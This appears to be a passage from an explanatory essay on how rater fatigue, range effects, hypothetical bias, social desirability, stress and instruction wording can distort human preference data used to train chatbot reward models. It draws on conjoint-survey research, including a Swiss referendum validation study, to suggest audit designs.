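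Tired raters may settle for an answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. Kirk Bansak and co-authors tested this by giving people as many as 30 conjoint tasks in a study published in 2018 and by varying the number of attributes in one published in 2021. Satisficing increased only modestly in both studies, and the estimated effects were fairly stable.

Those results may not carry over to preference data, because a conjoint table takes seconds to read, whereas two chatbot responses can run to a thousand words. Fatigue could also change the trade-offs between attributes, because a tired rater can still see which response is longer but may stop checking facts. In the earlier example of missed errors, if the chance of noticing an error fell from 50% to 20%, the measured weight on correctness would fall from 0.98 to 0.37, while the weight on length might not change.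 An auditor can check for this by showing pairs in random order and estimating separate weights for the start and end of each session.

Raters may also judge a level by comparing it with the others they have seen. A response of 250 words looks long after several answers of 80 words, and short after several of 600. If raters respond to where a length falls within the range, a wider range lowers the weight per word. For example, the earlier weight of 0.0033 per word adds 0.57 to a response's log-odds over a range of 170 words. If the full range still added 0.57 when it was 520 words wide, the weight would fall to 0.0011 per word. To test this, the auditor can give two groups of raters different ranges but include some identical pairs. If the groups vote differently on those pairs, the range has affected their preferences and not just the auditor's calculation of the weights.

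### Choices without consequences

People who choose between products in a survey don't have to pay for what they pick. Hypothetical bias is the difference between these choices and the ones people make when something is at stake. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in the first part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed studies that compared the two:

| Field | Studies | Main result |
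|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods, mostly food | 18 | 11 found strong evidence of bias |
| Environment | 15 | Mixed |
| Transport | 14 | 12 found bias |
| Health | 10 | 7 found little or none |

The bias can go in either direction. People usually overstate what they would pay, but several transport studies found the opposite. In one laboratory experiment, people valued avoiding an unexpected wait only 70% as much when the wait was imaginary as when they had to sit through it.

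Hypothetical questions tend to distort trade-offs between attributes less than decisions about whether to buy anything. In a 2004 study of beef steaks, people greatly overstated how likely they were to buy a steak, but the extra amount they said they would pay for a better one showed no significant bias. For preference data, this suggests that an experiment's attribute weights are more trustworthy than its share of "both bad" votes. Studies of hypothetical and real choices also commonly differ in scale, so an auditor should compare ratios of weights rather than the weights themselves.

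Some evidence suggests that the kind of attribute matters. In another food experiment, information about health risks had more influence on hypothetical choices, and information about taste had more influence when people had to buy and eat the food. By analogy, raters in a study might reward accuracy more, and ease of reading less, than they would when using a chatbot for themselves. The analogy may not hold, though, because a user who relies on a wrong answer about medicine has more reason to care about errors than a rater does.

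A question is incentive compatible if answering truthfully is in the respondent's own interest. The economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that survey answers carry economic information only if people care about the outcome and think their answers could affect it. Experimenters often create such a stake by picking one of a participant's choices at random and carrying it out, for example by making the participant buy the steak they chose. Chatbot studies can do the same by letting raters' votes decide which model they will use for a task of their own, much as Conlon and Schwardmann did.

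The stakes have to resemble those of ordinary use. If an auditor pays raters a bonus for picking the correct response, the bonus itself will raise the weight on correctness. Caprini and colleagues' plan partly avoids this problem because it ties the bonus to participants' estimates of accuracy, not to their ratings.

When real stakes are impractical, researchers can warn participants that people tend to answer differently in surveys than they would in real life, ask them to promise to answer honestly, or explain how the results will be used. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues (2021) found that such methods generally reduce hypothetical bias, and they recommend that every choice experiment use at least one. An auditor could use one of these methods with half the raters. A difference in weights between the two halves would show that the votes are sensitive to perceived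 stakes, although a warning can also make people overcorrect.

### Wanting to look good

People may also vote for the response they think they should prefer. In an audit, this social desirability bias would probably raise the weights on correctness and honesty and lower the weight on flattery. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment on hypothetical bias in which people overstated what they would give up to support a wildlife campaign, but not what they would give up for a voucher for themselves. The experimenters suggested that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, which costs nothing when the money isn't real.

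Conjoint experiments may reduce this bias because a rater who picks a flattering response can tell themselves, or the researcher, that they picked it for another reason, such as its clarity. Yusaku Horiuchi, Zachary Markovich and Teppei Yamamoto tested this idea in 2022 with questions about environmental conservation and candidates for Congress. Some participants saw pairs in which every attribute could vary, while others saw pairs that differed only in the sensitive attribute. The researchers added a control condition because people also pay more attention to an attribute when it is the only difference. They estimated that letting every attribute vary reduced the bias by an amount equal to about two-thirds of the sensitive attribute's AMCE. They call the result exploratory, partly because it depended on the statistical model.

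The edited pairs recommended earlier for measuring an attribute cleanly have a drawback. When two responses differ only in flattery, raters can easily guess what the study is about and may hide their taste for flattery. To check for this, an auditor could measure the weight on flattery both in such pairs and in pairs that differ in several ways, and do the same for an attribute raters have no reason to be embarrassed about, such as lists. If the weight on flattery rises relative to the weight on lists when the pairs differ in several ways, some raters were probably hiding their taste for flattery in the edited pairs.

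### Stress and the rater's state

A rater's preferences may change during the job. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, leads raters to prefer responses that immediately comfort and validate the user. Content moderators often work under such conditions, but there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses.

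The proposal matters because averaging doesn't remove a shift that many raters share. Suppose raters make 20% of their judgments under stress, which raises their chance of picking the more validating response from 50% to 65%. That response's win rate across all votes rises to 53%, and a reward model would learn an advantage of about 0.12 in log-odds. With a penalty of 0.1 in the training formula given earlier, that would multiply the odds of a validating response, relative to an otherwise equal one, by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

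These numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no data from raters and have not yet published results from their planned pilot. The pilot would check the outputs of three versions of one open model for excessive validation, so it could test their measuring tools but not whether stress changes raters' votes. Testing their most direct prediction, that the preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing material, requires records that companies keep private.

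A company with those records could test the prediction with little extra work by randomizing the order of tasks that raters already do and comparing votes on the same ordinary pairs after distressing and neutral material. If the weight on validation is higher after distressing material and returns to normal after a break, the rater's state is affecting the data. If all the weights shrink together, fatigue is a simpler explanation.

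### What the instructions ask for

Even an alert rater with clear preferences has to decide whose preferences to report. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a developer might give annotators. They can apply the developer's standards to new cases, supply evidence about facts or about what other people think, or decide for themselves as representatives of the public. The wording of a question can suggest any of these roles. "Which best fits company policy?" calls for the developer's standards, and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" calls for a prediction about others.

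The wording of the question could substantially change an attribute's weight. Suppose two responses are identical except that one uses a list. 60% of raters like lists, 40% dislike them just as strongly, and 90% correctly guess that most people like them. If raters are asked which response they prefer, 60% would choose the list, but if they are asked which response most people would prefer, 90% would choose it.

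| Question | Response with lists wins | Weight on lists |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | 60% | 0.41 |
| Which would most people prefer? | 90% | 2.2 |
| Which is better under a rule that says to ignore formatting? | 50% | 0 |

The raters have the same tastes in all three rows. An auditor who found a weight of 2.2 might think raters feel strongly about lists, when they only agree on what is popular.

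Developers have given annotators different roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they favored annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. A weight estimated from OpenAI's data therefore partly measures how well annotators learned the researchers' views. Selecting for agreement also gives paid annotators an incentive to match whoever checks their work. Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter them by agreement.

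Instructions are often unclear. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves open whether annotators should use the company's standards, the public's or their own. In a similar example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Repeating pairs can't reveal this problem, because each annotator may apply their own reading consistently.

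Coyne makes a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how much wording changes votes. An auditor can measure this by randomly assigning raters to different instructions and comparing the weights. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing the raters' role for each. A developer might ask experts whether a response is correct and ask a representative group of users which tone they like.

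### Do survey choices match real ones?

All of these biases could make an experiment's weights differ from those behind real decisions. A study in Switzerland compared the two unusually directly. Until 2003, some municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's sex, age, education, country of origin, years in Switzerland, language skills and integration, then voted in secret. Because the researchers knew what voters had read, they could estimate how each attribute affected real votes.

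In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) repeated the exercise as a survey in 2014. They recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and showed each ten screens of imaginary applicants in one of five formats. A separate group of students and university staff used one of these formats. The table compares 21 attribute effects, in percentage points, between the surveys and the referendums.

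| Format | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 |
| Two applicants described in text, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 |
| One applicant described in text | 4 | 17 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one (students and staff) | 7 | 28 |

The best format came close to the referendum results even for origin, the most sensitive attribute. Real voters had rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia 15 to 19 percentage points more often than similar applicants from the Netherlands, and the survey found almost the same penalty. This is encouraging because respondents had strong reason to hide such discrimination, and more than ten years separated the survey from the votes. The low average error is a little less impressive, though,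 because most other attributes had effects close to zero in the referendums and were easy to match.

The survey underestimated overall opposition, predicting that 21% of the real applicants would be rejected, when 37% were rejected in the referendums. Like the steak study, this suggests that experiments measure the effects of attributes better than they measure whether people will accept an option at all.

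The format closest to the leaflets, one applicant described in text, almost completely missed the penalty for origin. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that people paid less attention when they had nothing to compare. With this format, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% with the best format. Some of them may have favored naturalization, but the effect of origin shrank roughly in step as this share rose. People who saw pairs also spent about 60% more time on the task, without complaining more about its length or difficulty.

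Preference data usually come from forced choices between two responses, and the results only partly support that format. Showing applicants in pairs worked better than showing them one at a time, but making people choose one applicant produced larger errors than letting them accept or reject each. The forced choice greatly exaggerated the advantage of having been born in Switzerland. An auditor could therefore ask raters whether each response is acceptable as well as which is better. The poor results from students and staff suggest that whoever is available may be a poor substitute for a developer's own annotators.

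A similar test for chatbot responses would need real decisions, the same attributes in both settings, and people from the same population. For a dataset audit, the real decisions are the annotators' ordinary votes. A developer could add designed pairs to the normal workload without marking them as a test, then show similar pairs to other annotators from the same pool in an announced study. If the weights match, announced studies are a reasonable guide to routine votes. The developer should tell annotators in advance that their work may include tests, without saying which pairs are tests.

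Predicting what users want is harder. A chatbot company could randomly vary length, formatting or tone in live responses and record whether people copy the answer, ask again or come back the next day. It would then ask similar users to choose between the same versions in an experiment. The Swiss researchers could list everything that voters had read about an applicant, but a chatbot's users bring their own knowledge and plans to every question, so the experiment would match real use less closely.

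Correctness needs a different benchmark because a company should not insert errors into answers that people rely on, and a user who never discovers an error may come back as often as one who got the right answer. A test could give volunteers a task with a checkable result, such as planning a budget, and let them choose between two chatbots for a second round. Half would learn how accurate the first answers were before choosing. If raters' votes matched only the uninformed half's choices, the votes would predict which chatbot people use, but not which one they would use if they knew how often it was wrong.
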